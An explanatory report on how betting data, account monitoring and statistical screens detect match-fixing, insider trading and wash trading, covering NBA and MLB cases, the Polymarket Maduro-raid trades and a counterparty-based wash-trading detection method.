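The statistics site FiveThirtyEight argued at the time that betting data alone could not identify match-fixers in tennis. BuzzFeed largely agreed, and withheld the players' names because it had no access to their phones or bank accounts. But students at Stanford soon matched the published data to real players, some of whom then had to deny fixing matches even though nobody had formally accused them.

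Better evidence that tennis had a problem came from an independent review led by the barrister Adam Lewis, which surveyed about 3,200 players. Its 2018 interim report said that 464 of them claimed first-hand knowledge of match-fixing. The survey could not be used to identify who was guilty either, but its findings did not depend on interpreting the odds.

### An early exit from a basketball game

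A proposition bet, or prop bet, is a bet on one player's performance or one event rather than on the result, for example that a basketball player will score under 5.5 points. The reference price for these bets is weak. Dozens of bookmakers follow the betting on who will win a big game, but far fewer people study how many rebounds a substitute will collect, and the odds depend heavily on how long the coach plays him.

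Jontay Porter was a substitute centre for the Toronto Raptors. On 20 March 2024 he left a game after about three minutes, saying that he was ill. A bettor had staked $80,000 on a parlay, a single bet that wins only if several outcomes all occur. It would have paid $1.1 million if Porter fell short in every category it covered. The NBA said that betting operators and a monitoring organisation reported the bet, and that the operator that took it froze it.

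The odds on that parlay imply a chance of about 7%, close to the one-in-sixteen chance of winning four independent even-money bets. But these four bets are linked, because a man who plays three minutes is almost certain to have few points, rebounds and assists. A single decision to play so little can therefore win all four. Front Office Sports quotes an industry source who gives heavy money on the "under" of a role player as an example of aberrational betting. It also quotes the chief executive of the betting company Fanatics, who defines such betting as a "big deviation" from the money expected.

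The bets at this stage could also have had an honest explanation, since Porter had already left a January game early with an eye problem and a bettor might reasonably have doubted his fitness. Messages between Porter and the bettors ruled that out. According to the criminal complaint that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed in June 2024, Porter told bettors beforehand that he would leave early, after one of them had pressed him to clear his gambling debts this way. He pleaded guilty the following month.

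The case of Terry Rozier, another NBA player, shows that the outcome can depend on who investigates. In March 2023, sportsbooks reported unusual bets on his statistics in one game. The league investigated and found no violation. Federal prosecutors, who can obtain phones and bank records, charged him over the same game in October 2025. Rozier pleaded not guilty.

An alert does not always prevent a payout either. Steptoe's *Expanding Integrity Risks for Gaming Operators* describes a college basketball case in which BetMGM's sportsbook flagged a bettor's parlays on one player's statistics, but only after he had collected nearly $16,000 in winnings. Investigators say he shared the money with others, including the player.

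The larger college prosecution of 2026 adds little on this point. In January, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over games in American colleges and in China's professional league. Most of the alleged fixes concerned a team's margin of defeat, where odds already give a usable signal, and the charges rest on messages and payments. Still, two of the accused bettors also faced charges in the NBA cases, so investigators who follow people from one sport to another may find what screening any single league would miss.

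### Two pitches in June

The narrowest bets are on single pitches. A bettor can wager that the next pitch will be a ball (outside the strike zone) rather than a strike, or that it will be slower than a stated speed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) accused two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, of fixing such outcomes for money.

Prosecutors alleged that Ortiz agreed to open the second inning on 15 June 2025 with a ball in exchange for about $5,000. Around 40 minutes before the game, two bettors staked about $13,000 on that pitch and collected $26,000. Twelve days later, a group staked about $18,000 on his first pitch of the third inning and collected $37,000. ESPN reported that the monitoring firm IC360 alerted sportsbooks to the bets on those two pitches, and Sports Illustrated's *Luis Ortiz Gambling Investigation Sparked by Two Individual Pitches*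 repeated the report. The sportsbook FanDuel had also flagged the bets before Ortiz went on leave, according to *FanDuel Flags Ortiz Bets as Clase Trial Reveals Transfers* (Johnny K., 2026).

Both bets paid about even money, which implies a chance near 50%. An honest bettor would need a reason to think that a particular pitch, an hour or more away, was more likely than that to miss. The best reason would be knowledge of the batter, but Enthony Díaz, a cooperating bettor, testified that he placed one of the bets without knowing who would be at the plate. Meridiano's *Apostador confiesa cómo ganó 32.000 dólares con dos pitcheos de Luis Ortiz* (2026) reports his testimony and adds that he told his daughter to make the same bet.

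It is unclear why nobody is known to have noticed Clase, whose part in the scheme began in May 2023. Bettors won about $58,000 on one of his pitches that June, more than on either of Ortiz's. In Defector's *What's One Rigged Pitch?*, Kathryn Xu suggests that the individual stakes on Ortiz may have been larger, that bets on a starting pitcher may stand out more, or that monitoring had improved. The first explanation is consistent with how the bets worked. Many bets on Clase required a pitch to be both slow and outside the zone, and such combined bets pay more per dollar, so a large win did not necessarily require a large stake.

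Nobody would have caught Clase from his pitching record. Xu compared how often his first pitch was a ball against the first batter of an inning and against all other batters.

| Season | First batter of the inning | All other batters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| 2024 | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 44.2% | 34.6% |

The 2025 gap looks suspicious, but 2023 shows no gap, even though prosecutors alleged rigged pitches in both seasons. Because a relief pitcher faces few first batters, luck alone typically shifts such a percentage by about seven points over 50 innings, so even the 2025 gap is weak evidence.

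The bettors' results are not decisive either. Between 2023 and 2025 one of them built parlays on eight Clase pitches being balls (or hitting the batter), and seven were. If each pitch had a 44% chance, luck would produce a record at least that good about once in 64 sets of eight bets. That is persuasive evidence against a man already suspected for other reasons, but among 10,000 customers with eight such bets each, more than 150 would match it by luck. The remaining pitch was also outside the strike zone, and the bet lost only because the batter swung at it.

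Evidence from outside the betting data persuaded the prosecutors. On 17 May 2025 Clase texted a bettor during a game to ask whether he was "ready", and about ten minutes later the group won around $10,000 on one of his pitches. After the first Ortiz pitch, $10,000 went in smaller transfers to people in the Dominican Republic, and Clase told Ortiz to have them call the money "payment for a horse". Before the second Ortiz pitch, bank cameras filmed Clase withdrawing $50,000 in cash and, about an hour later, the bettor depositing $15,000 at the same branch.

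At trial the defence challenged the gamblers, not the calculations. Ortiz's lawyer showed that on 11 May 2025, a month before the alleged scheme reached Ortiz, Díaz had made 91 bets unconnected to any fix, 19 of them on Ortiz's pitches. Some of the accused accounts therefore bet on pitches habitually, so an analyst should compare a bet with the account's usual betting before calling it unusual. Díaz had also lost his first two bets within the scheme, of $3,316 and about $4,000. The defence argued that the man who sold him the tips was only guessing. That man wanted 70% of the winnings and no share of the losses, so he would have made money even by guessing. The catcher Bo Naylor, who had caught seven of the disputed Clase pitches, testified that they looked normal.

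On 7 December 2026 the jury convicted Clase on all four conspiracy counts: wire fraud, honest services fraud, sports bribery and money laundering. It convicted Ortiz only of the money-laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the rest, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) reports that neither man had been sentenced that day and that baseball's own investigation had not published any findings. Jurors do not give reasons, but the pitches behind the alert were Ortiz's, and the jury acquitted him of fraud and bribery. The alert led investigators to a real scheme but was a poor guide to each man's part in it.

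The day after prosecutors made the charges public, and long before the verdict, Major League Baseball (MLB, 2025) announced that operators covering more than 98% of the US betting market would cap bets on single pitches at $200 and bar them from parlays. In a statement in Fox Sports' *MLB, sportsbooks cap bets on individual pitches in response to pitch-rigging scandal*, the league blamed "one-off events that can be determined by a single player". MLB considers most other prop bets safer because they depend on several events, though Porter controlled several at once by leaving the court. Under the cap, the $18,000 staked on Ortiz's second pitch would take 90 bets. No single bet would look odd, so a monitor would have to recognise that they belong together.

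### Watching the accounts

In the corner-kick case in Sportradar's 2025 review, the match odds showed nothing unusual, but the company's AI system detected that accounts which rarely bet on corners were suddenly doing so together. The system compared each account's bets with its own history rather than comparing odds with a reference price. Besides odds, Sportradar's *Anti-Match-Fixing Detection* lists operators' reports and account-level staking data from hundreds of bookmakers as sources for detecting suspicious betting.

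A hypothetical example shows why even a strong-looking pattern of this kind still needs to be reviewed by a person. Suppose a corner market draws 200 bets over a 90-minute match, and 10% of them normally come from people who seldom bet on corners. An average five-minute window then holds about one such bet. If the bets arrived independently, ten in one window would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million windows. But Sportradar says it covers more than a million matches, each with 18 of these windows, so chance alone would produce about five such clusters every year. Shared advice would produce far more, because a popular tipster can send hundreds of strangers to the same obscure bet at once, and so could an AI model that gives them all the same answer.

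Sportradar's analysts confirmed that the corner bets were suspicious, but the company does not report that anyone proved a fix. Its annual totals also count suspicious matches rather than proven fixes. The total went from 1,128 in 2024 to 1,116 in 2025, while the number that AI helped to identify rose from 436 to 682, so the number found without AI fell from 692 to 434. If the amount of fixing stayed the same, AI mostly took over work that other methods were already doing. If fixing fell, AI may have found cases that other methods would have missed. The published numbers are not enough to tell which happened.

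The rate is also hard to interpret. It fell by about 14%, from one suspicious match in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025. Multiplying by the number of suspicious matches gives roughly 686,000 monitored matches in 2024 and 790,000 in 2025, so nearly all of the fall comes from monitoring more matches. If the added matches were low-risk, the rate would fall even with no less match-fixing. In cricket, suspicious matches rose from 16 to 59, which Sportradar attributes to both the growth of short competitions and better detection. In 91% of the cricket cases, it suspected players of manipulating particular events, such as the runs scored in an over (six balls), often with only one or two people involved.

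### Sharing what each bookmaker sees

In the Clase case, the bettors used two platforms, and one bettor had someone else open an additional account for him. Each sportsbook saw only its own share of the betting. To address this problem, Sportradar launched its Integrity Exchange in January 2025, which lets operators report suspected fixes to each other in real time. Sportradar credits the platform with a 36% rise in confirmed suspicious activity. Part of that rise comes from the alerts themselves, because a bookmaker that has just received one will look harder at its own bets on that match and find more odd ones than it otherwise would.

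The International Betting Integrity Association, run by licensed betting operators, works in a similar way. When a member sees unusual betting on an event, it sends an alert, and the other members check their own customers' accounts. The association passes the cases that still look suspicious to the sport and the regulator. It reported 219 suspicious alerts for 2024, about a fifth of the number of matches Sportradar flagged that year. The two organisations have different members, methods and definitions, so neither figure can be used as a count of fixes.

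The weakness of both networks is that operators take part to avoid losing money or to satisfy a regulator. Bookmakers have little reason to look for a fix that loses them little money, and unlicensed bookmakers usually have no duty to report anything. Some unlicensed bookmakers take bets on credit through agents, so they may have no named account to check. The bets in the Porter and Clase cases came to light because the bettors used licensed companies that kept records of their customers' identities.

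## Price gaps and well-timed trades on prediction markets

Outside researchers can follow single accounts on Polymarket's international site, but not on Kalshi unless the company shares its records. Polymarket's international site records every trade on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which account (called a wallet) bought what and when, but it doesn't ask traders who they are. Kalshi verifies identities, as a licensed sportsbook does, but its public trade reports carry no user identifier, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026).

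Two Polymarket cases show how well the signals from sports betting carry over to prediction markets. One involved a price that looked wrong, and the other involved suspiciously early trades. Nobody has alleged that AI placed the bets in either case. AI's possible roles are in monitoring and in programs that copy successful accounts.

### One trader and the 2024 election

In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's price for Donald Trump averaged 59.5 cents. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that this was 2.4 cents above Kalshi's price and one to two cents above the prices at the betting exchange Betfair and British bookmakers. At the same time, one trader was using several Polymarket accounts to build a position of more than $30 million on Trump. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark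 and colleagues, 2026) put the position at $45 million.

The economist Rajiv Sethi told The Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely explanation. Polymarket traced the accounts to a French trader and said it had found no evidence of manipulation, though the company had an interest in that conclusion. But Sethi also withdrew his suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader believed that the polls understated Trump's support, and he later said he had paid for polls of his own. If so, this was lawful informed trading.

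Splitting the money among several accounts fits a sincere bettor better than a manipulator, even though it looks sinister. Someone who believes in a bet has reason to hide its size so they can buy cheaply, while a manipulator wants the trade to be noticed because an unnoticed one does little to move the price.

Trump's victory doesn't show that the price was right. Crane and Strumpf scored the forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). In the national race, the markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252. Because the race had a single outcome, this score mostly ranks forecasters by the probability they gave Trump. A constant forecast of 59.5% scores 0.164 and a constant 50% scores 0.25. A manipulator who had pushed Trump's price up would have improved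 Polymarket's score. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so the states are far from seven independent tests.

The trade that should have closed the gap was to buy Trump on Kalshi at the average price of 57.1 cents and bet against him on Polymarket at 40.5 cents. It cost 97.6 cents for a one-dollar payout, a return of about 2.5% before fees. But Gebele and Matthes note that Kalshi's contract settled on the inauguration and Polymarket's on the media's calls of the result. If Trump won, the bettor would wait until 20 January 2025 for the money, and if Trump won but never took office, both bets would lose. The bettor would also need access to both venues, and Polymarket did not admit US residents. The 2.4-cent gap is in any case within the 2–4% that Gebele and Matthes found to be ordinary between matched contracts.

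A small price gap would not have ruled out manipulation on Polymarket either. Where arbitrage works, it moves the other venue's price in the same direction, so the gap measures only the part of any manipulated price change that did not spread.

### How much money bends a price

Smart and colleagues built a simulated market to find out when one rich trader, or "whale", can distort the price. Their agents are simple rule-following programs, not language models. A hundred of them trade a contract on a two-way election for 100 rounds, while the contract's true value drifts at random. In each round, every agent receives a noisy reading of that value, blends it with its previous estimate, and buys if the price is below its new estimate or sells if it is above. The whale ignores the readings and keeps a fixed valuation, about ten cents above the true value at the start. Smart and colleagues varied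 the whale's share of all the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran 100 simulations at each step.

The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which made it some 67 times as rich as the average agent. A short derivation explains the pattern. Each agent's order is proportional to its budget and to the difference between its valuation and the price. The price settles where buying equals selling. If the whale holds a share ρ of the money and values the contract at W, while everyone else values it correctly at η on average, the price m satisfies

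(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0,

which rearranges to

m − η = ρ × (W − η).

The price error equals the whale's share of the money in the market times its misjudgement of the contract's value. A whale that holds 40% of the money and overvalues the contract by ten cents makes the price four cents too high. A whale with more extreme views needs less money to cause the same error. If Kalshi's 57.1 cents had been the right price for Trump and the French trader had valued the contract at 80 cents, he could have produced Polymarket's 2.4-cent gap with about a tenth of the money in the market.

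The error lasts longer when the other traders give more weight to their old estimates. When the price is close to the truth, an agent that puts a weight of 0.3 on its previous estimate loses 97% of its error in three rounds, while an agent that puts a weight of 0.8 on it still has about half. Herding in this model means that agents treat the price itself as information. Small and moderate amounts of it had little effect on the recovery. When the agents relied only on the price, the error faded more slowly and the price began to swing back and forth, because nothing was left to pull it towards the truth.

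A round in the simulation doesn't correspond to an hour or a day, so the model can't show how long a whale could have propped up Trump's price. It also builds in a way for the price to recover, because every ordinary agent receives readings centred on the true value. Real traders have no such signal of how people intend to vote, so in a close election, honest traders may not know which way to correct a price, or that it needs correcting.

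### Thirteen trades before a raid

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Soon after the announcement, the press and social media reported unusual trading on Polymarket. An account called Burdensome-Mix, opened on 26 December, had bet only on outcomes such as Maduro losing power, or US forces entering Venezuela, by the end of January. It made 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, spent $33,934 and gained about $409,881, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), which cites the indictment.

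The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), alleges that most of the gain came from a single contract. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* puts the complaint's figures at more than 436,000 shares and more than $404,000 in profit. Since each winning share paid a dollar, the average price was about seven cents. If that price was fair, the bet had a one in fourteen chance of winning, and many people make long-shot bets on world events, so the win could have been luck. The trades were a good reason to look for the account's owner, but they were weak evidence for a conviction.

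Polymarket says it flagged the trading to the authorities and worked with investigators. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he helped plan and carry out the raid, had access to classified information about it from about 8 December, and had signed agreements not to reveal such information. It also alleges that he sent most of the winnings to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and gave a false reason when he asked Polymarket to delete the account. All of this corroboration comes from outside the price chart, and his alleged role in the raid is the most important part because it would explain how the owner of a week-old account could know what other traders didn't.

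Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. His lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, and they suggest that he could have relied on public information. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that one of them told the court, "All of this information was out there." A price of seven cents suggests that the public information had convinced few traders. But trading on an unpopular opinion is lawful, and prosecutors have to show that he relied on more than that.

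Prosecutors also have to win a legal argument, because three of the five charges may depend on whether the contracts were "swaps", a class of derivative that federal commodities law covers. They say the contracts were swaps because they paid out on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The defence calls them bets. Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case and left the question for the trial. The accused could win on the law even if the account of the trading is correct, as Skënderbeu did when it overturned its Albanian sanctions. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) describes the criminal and civil cases as the first in which the two agencies alleged insider trading on prediction markets, so there is little precedent.

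### Where stock-market screens go wrong

Stock-market regulators have spent decades building software to catch insider trading. DeNault and Taylor, in *Prediction Market Surveillance*, argue that much of it works poorly on prediction markets. Both have a stake in the subject. Robert DeNault is Kalshi's head of enforcement, and Daniel Taylor, an accounting professor, joined a surveillance committee there, according to O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi Ups Surveillance, Says It Referred ‘Several’ Cases To Law Enforcement*. But their points are mostly arithmetic, which readers can check.

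The standard stock-market screen starts with a large price move, such as a 40% jump on drug trial results, and compares trades made just before it with those traders' usual habits. This works because stock-market insiders seldom know the future price, so it makes sense for them to trade at the last moment. Someone who has seen a company's earnings early can still lose money if the chief executive resigns the next day. DeNault and Taylor point out that even criminals who hacked press releases before publication did not always profit.

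A prediction-market insider may know the outcome itself. If a contract pays out on a restaurant chain's quarterly profit margin, an employee who has seen the figure knows whether it will be worth a dollar or nothing. The employee should buy at once, since waiting only gives the information time to leak. A screen that covers the last few hours would miss the trade, and so the platform has to go back over profitable positions after settlement. Late trading is still the likely pattern where the outcome isn't fixed until shortly before it becomes public, as with an interest-rate decision. (On contracts that depend on Bitcoin's price over five minutes, a trader may even be able to bring the outcome about.)

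Burdensome-Mix fits somewhere in between. According to prosecutors, it started trading a week before the raid, 19 days after Van Dyke gained access to the plans. But Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that its largest trades came only hours before the announcement.

Percentage moves are also a poor measure when prices must stay between zero and one dollar. A 40% rise takes a contract from 5 cents to 7, or from 50 to 70, but a contract at 80 cents can't rise that much. Changes in odds are a better measure. Moving from 5 to 7 cents multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while moving from 50 to 70 multiplies them by 2.3. A move from 80 to 95 cents raises the price by only 19% but multiplies the odds by 4.75. DeNault and Taylor prefer to measure how much a trader gained, which avoids the problem.

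Win rates mislead most of all. DeNault and Taylor say that a stock trader without inside information should win on fewer than 70% of trades, even on a generous estimate. On a prediction market, anyone can win nearly always by "bonding", which means buying contracts at 98 cents and waiting for them to pay a dollar. To judge a record fairly, we can compare the wins with the number that the prices predicted:

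z = (W − sum of p) / square root of the sum of p(1 − p).

Here W is the number of wins and p is the price of each contract in dollars. The sum of p is the expected number of wins, and the square root measures how far luck typically moves the actual number from it. A z near zero means the trader did about as well as the prices implied. Suppose a trader wins 22 times out of 23.

| Price of each contract | Expected wins | z | Chance of at least 22 wins by luck |
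|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21.85 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 18.4 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 11.5 | 4.4 | about 1 in 350,000 |

A 96% win rate is unremarkable in the first row but highly unusual in the last. But Polymarket had 2.39 million active wallets between January 2024 and March 2026. If each had bought 23 contracts at 50 cents, about seven would have achieved that win rate by luck alone.

The formula assumes the contracts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose a trader makes 13 bets at seven cents each, all of which win if a certain raid takes place. The bets win or lose together, so luck produces a perfect record 7% of the time. The formula treats them as separate events and gives a z of 13, which would all but rule out luck. Burdensome-Mix comes close to this case, because its 13 trades all concerned one country in one month.

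The formula also needs the price of every bet. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, by the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket and 25% in political markets. Without the average price, we can't tell whether the political bettors beat the market. If they paid 20 cents on average, they won five percentage points more often than the price implied, but if they paid 30 cents, they lost money.

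### Screening a whole venue

Mitts and Ofir screened all Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026, covering more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each wallet separately in each market, since an insider may know about only one event. The score combines the bet's size relative to other people's bets and to the wallet's own habits, its profit, its timing before the event, and how one-sided the wallet's bets were.

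The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. That win rate is more than 60 standard deviations above what Mitts and Ofir obtained from randomly shuffled data. They call the $143 million a lower bound because they examined only purchases, left out positions under $500 and could not catch traders who deliberately kept their bets small.

The 69.9% win rate is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because profit is one of the five ingredients of the score and the screen therefore selects partly for winners. The comparison with shuffled data corrects for this only if the shuffled bets went through the same selection. The win rate is also not adjusted for the prices paid. The average profit per flagged pair is about $680, which is modest for trading on a state secret. Some of the pairs may well involve insiders, but many probably involve ordinary traders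 who did well.

Most of the 20 trades ranked most suspicious were bets on the 2024 presidential election, according to the crypto news site Coinlive, and nobody had inside knowledge of how 150 million people would vote. A large, confident, one-sided bet that wins gets a high score whether the trader relied on a secret or on a private poll. Mitts and Ofir therefore call such trading "informed", and acknowledge that they can't see a trader's hedges elsewhere or rule out coincidence. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says there is a problem but that its scope "is open for debate".

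Other screens are narrower. The one that flagged 1,950 accounts chose them from 1.72 million, or about one in 900. Nechepurenko notes that this method picked out an account with a profit of $409,882, within a dollar of the figure in the Van Dyke indictment. The match is encouraging, but the account was already notorious by then. The same researchers separately test for skill by comparing an account's record with versions in which the direction of each trade is random. That test excludes one-time insiders by design, because it needs a history of trades.

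Small differences in how a screen defines suspicious trading can change which traders it flags. In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published a second analysis, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, which covered 78,496 long-shot bets by 12,355 wallets. It counted a bet as a long shot only if the wallet staked at least $2,500 within an hour. It labeled wallets "Orcas" if they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. The 152 Orcas in military markets had won more than $8 million. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* that Van Dyke was not among them because he built his position more slowly.

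Orcas in military markets won 97.2% of the time on average, but they were chosen for winning, so their win rate was bound to be high. Luck will also produce some perfect records among wallets with very few bets. Anyone who makes two bets at 30 cents has a 9% chance of winning both. The Orcas' other behavior is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who won. More than half made their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account, and they were more likely than other long-shot bettors to pay in from well-known exchanges and cash out into ordinary money. They look like people who came to Polymarket for one purpose, but newcomers drawn to the site by a big news story, such as a war scare, would look much the same.

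### What the platforms can see

Polymarket announced in April 2026 that it would work with Chainalysis, a company that traces money on blockchains. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026) describes a detection model "designed to surface patterns consistent with insider knowledge", along with tools that produce evidence for police and regulators. Tracing matters because Polymarket's own records don't contain names. If a wallet received its money from a large cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange probably knows who the customer is, and investigators can demand its records. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to follow the Orcas' money in the same way, but often got stuck at wallets that pool many users' funds because it had no power to demand anything from the companies that run them.

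Even a good trace identifies only a wallet, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cautions that a wallet may not correspond to one person. A trader may use several wallets or share one with other people.

Kalshi chose Solidus Labs, whose software had mainly served cryptocurrency exchanges, to monitor its trades. Solidus calls its product "agentic", meaning that AI agents do part of the surveillance, but this vendor description doesn't specify how much the agents decide or how often they err. Kalshi has since added checks that apply before anyone trades. It plans to collect employment information from prospective buyers of certain sensitive contracts, so that it could notice, for instance, an employee betting on the employer's results. Kalshi has also connected a service that lets firms monitor their own staff's trades on prediction markets. For cases like the profit-margin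 contract, an employer's staff list is likely to be more useful than a better statistical screen, because it identifies the people who could know the answer.

Kalshi's co-founder Tarek Mansour said in February 2026 that the company had run more than 200 investigations in a year, that over a dozen had become active cases, and that it had referred several to law enforcement. Roughly one investigation in fifteen therefore led to a case. The rest may have been false positives or may have involved insiders against whom Kalshi could find no evidence. Kalshi said its new surveillance committee would publish statistics on flagged trades, which would be more informative if they included the reason for closing each investigation.

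### Programs that trade and programs that copy

No published study appears to have measured what share of prediction-market trading is done by machines, though vendors often say it is most of it. Studies have instead measured how concentrated the trading is, which is weaker evidence of automation. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of all trading. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of "makers", the traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them, accounted for 84.1% of the makers' volume. Posting and updating thousands of offers is a task suited to software. But a rich gambler trading by hand can also reach the top of the volume rankings, as the French trader may have done, and some of the volume may be wash trading.

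Crane and Strumpf report that traders with more than 5,000 trades each made up 79% of the volume in Kalshi's election markets between 4 October and 5 November 2024. Each of them averaged more than 150 trades a day. One large order can fill as dozens of small trades, so some of these traders may have placed their orders by hand, but it is a fair guess that software did much of the trading.

Trading software doesn't necessarily use AI. Most of what a market-making program does is arithmetic with fixed rules. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed ten projects that offer investment "agents" for cryptocurrency and found that the vast majority of the agents do not trade autonomously. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades and waits for the user's approval. The survey didn't cover prediction markets, but its findings are a reason to discount claims that AI agents have taken them over.

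Some programs copy the trades of accounts with good records, which they can watch because Polymarket's wallets are public. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders* found that, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots took positions that Orcas had taken first. In one case Chepkova describes, an Orca bet on US military action hours before the June strikes, and a bot followed with $200,000 and a large trader with $100,000.

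*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying with 20 live trades, and 13 went through at a higher price than the original, with a median gap of one cent. An extra cent adds 14% to the cost of a seven-cent contract and takes half the profit from a bonding trade at 98 cents. The study also found that Polymarket's most profitable wallets added to existing positions nearly five times as often as they opened new ones, which gives copiers time to join in. The slow build-up that kept Van Dyke out of the Orca list is therefore normal for successful traders, and a screen for it would flag a great many of them.

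When traders copy an insider, the signal becomes easier for a monitor to detect but harder to interpret. Suppose an insider stakes $20,000 and copiers add $300,000. The price and volume jump, but about 94% of the suspicious money now belongs to people who know only that a certain wallet bought. Their trades all follow from the insider's one decision, yet they are early, one-sided and profitable, which is most of what raises Mitts and Ofir's score.

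The ledger records the time of each trade, and the first buyer is a better suspect than later ones. But the order of trades isn't conclusive, because several accounts may be reacting to the same news report, and the fastest only appears to lead the others. Copiers may also follow a wallet whose owner was only lucky. Their money then raises the price, which makes the owner seem to have foreseen the rise.

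Copiers can also create price gaps between venues, because they can follow wallets on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. If a popular wallet buys and its followers do the same, Polymarket's price can rise above Kalshi's for a while without anyone trying to manipulate either market.

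## Wash trading between linked accounts on Polymarket

Unlike copied trades, which are real bets, wash trades have the same person or group on both sides, so they raise recorded volume without anyone taking a real position. US law prohibits wash trading because other people rely on volume. Traders take high volume as a sign that many people support a price, and Polymarket's home page ranks contracts by their volume over the past day.

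The main study of wash trading on Polymarket is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College. They analysed every trade on the exchange from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026. One of them is Rajiv Sethi, the economist who suspected the French election trader of manipulation and then withdrew the suggestion.

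### Accounts that trade with each other

On 16 November 2024 two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The shares were NO contracts on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and they cost 98.3 cents each. About $7,200 of capital therefore produced about $645,000 of trading volume.

An older way to find such trades is to look for closed loops, sets of trades that leave every participant with the position they started with. Victor and Weintraud (2021) used this method on two other venues in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*. But an outsider's order can break a loop. After the 90th trade between the MAY wallets, both ended up holding shares, apparently because an outsider's order got in between.

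Rapid buying and selling is not proof either. On Intrade, an earlier prediction market, two of the largest traders in the 2012 presidential contract were arbitrageurs who closed more than half their positions in the same second they opened them.

Sirolly and colleagues look at who trades with whom. An exchange matches orders by price, so honest traders don't normally choose their counterparties and should trade with many different people. In the month from 23 October 2024, one network of 1,028 wallets accounted for 21% of the shares traded in Polymarket's sports markets. If orders had been matched at random across those markets, its members would have traded with each other roughly one time in five, but they did so more than 99% of the time.

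### Scoring an account by its counterparties

Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing means cutting a position by at least 99.5% from its peak. An account that always holds its contracts until settlement starts at 0.

The program then updates every score at once:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of the account's counterparties.

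The average gives more weight to counterparties the account trades with more. The program repeats the update until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds on the real data. Sirolly and colleagues chose the equal split between the two halves as a default, and they say a more systematic choice would be worth studying.

Five imaginary accounts show what the updates do. A and B belong to the same person. M is an honest market maker that buys and sells all day and keeps no position. C and D are ordinary bettors who buy and wait for the result. A and B trade 95 shares with each other, and each trades 5 with M. M also trades 45 with C and 45 with D.

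A, B and M all start at 1, so the starting scores don't separate the market maker, M, from the wash traders, A and B. M does 10% of its trading with accounts that score 1 and 90% with accounts that score 0, so its counterparties average 0.1. In the first round, its score falls to (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. A trades only with accounts that score 1, so its score stays at 1.

| Account | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
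|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (one owner) | 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| M (market maker) | 1 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| C and D (bettors) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.388 | 0.354 |

M's score falls because its customers hold on to their bets. A and B have almost no customers, so theirs barely moves.

In the last step, the program sets a score cut-off for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, and flags a trade only if both accounts score above it. It chooses the cut-off that best separates suspects from everyone else, as measured by the leak, which is the share of trading involving a suspect that has a non-suspect on the other side. If the leak is above 10% at every allowed cut-off, the program flags nothing in that market.

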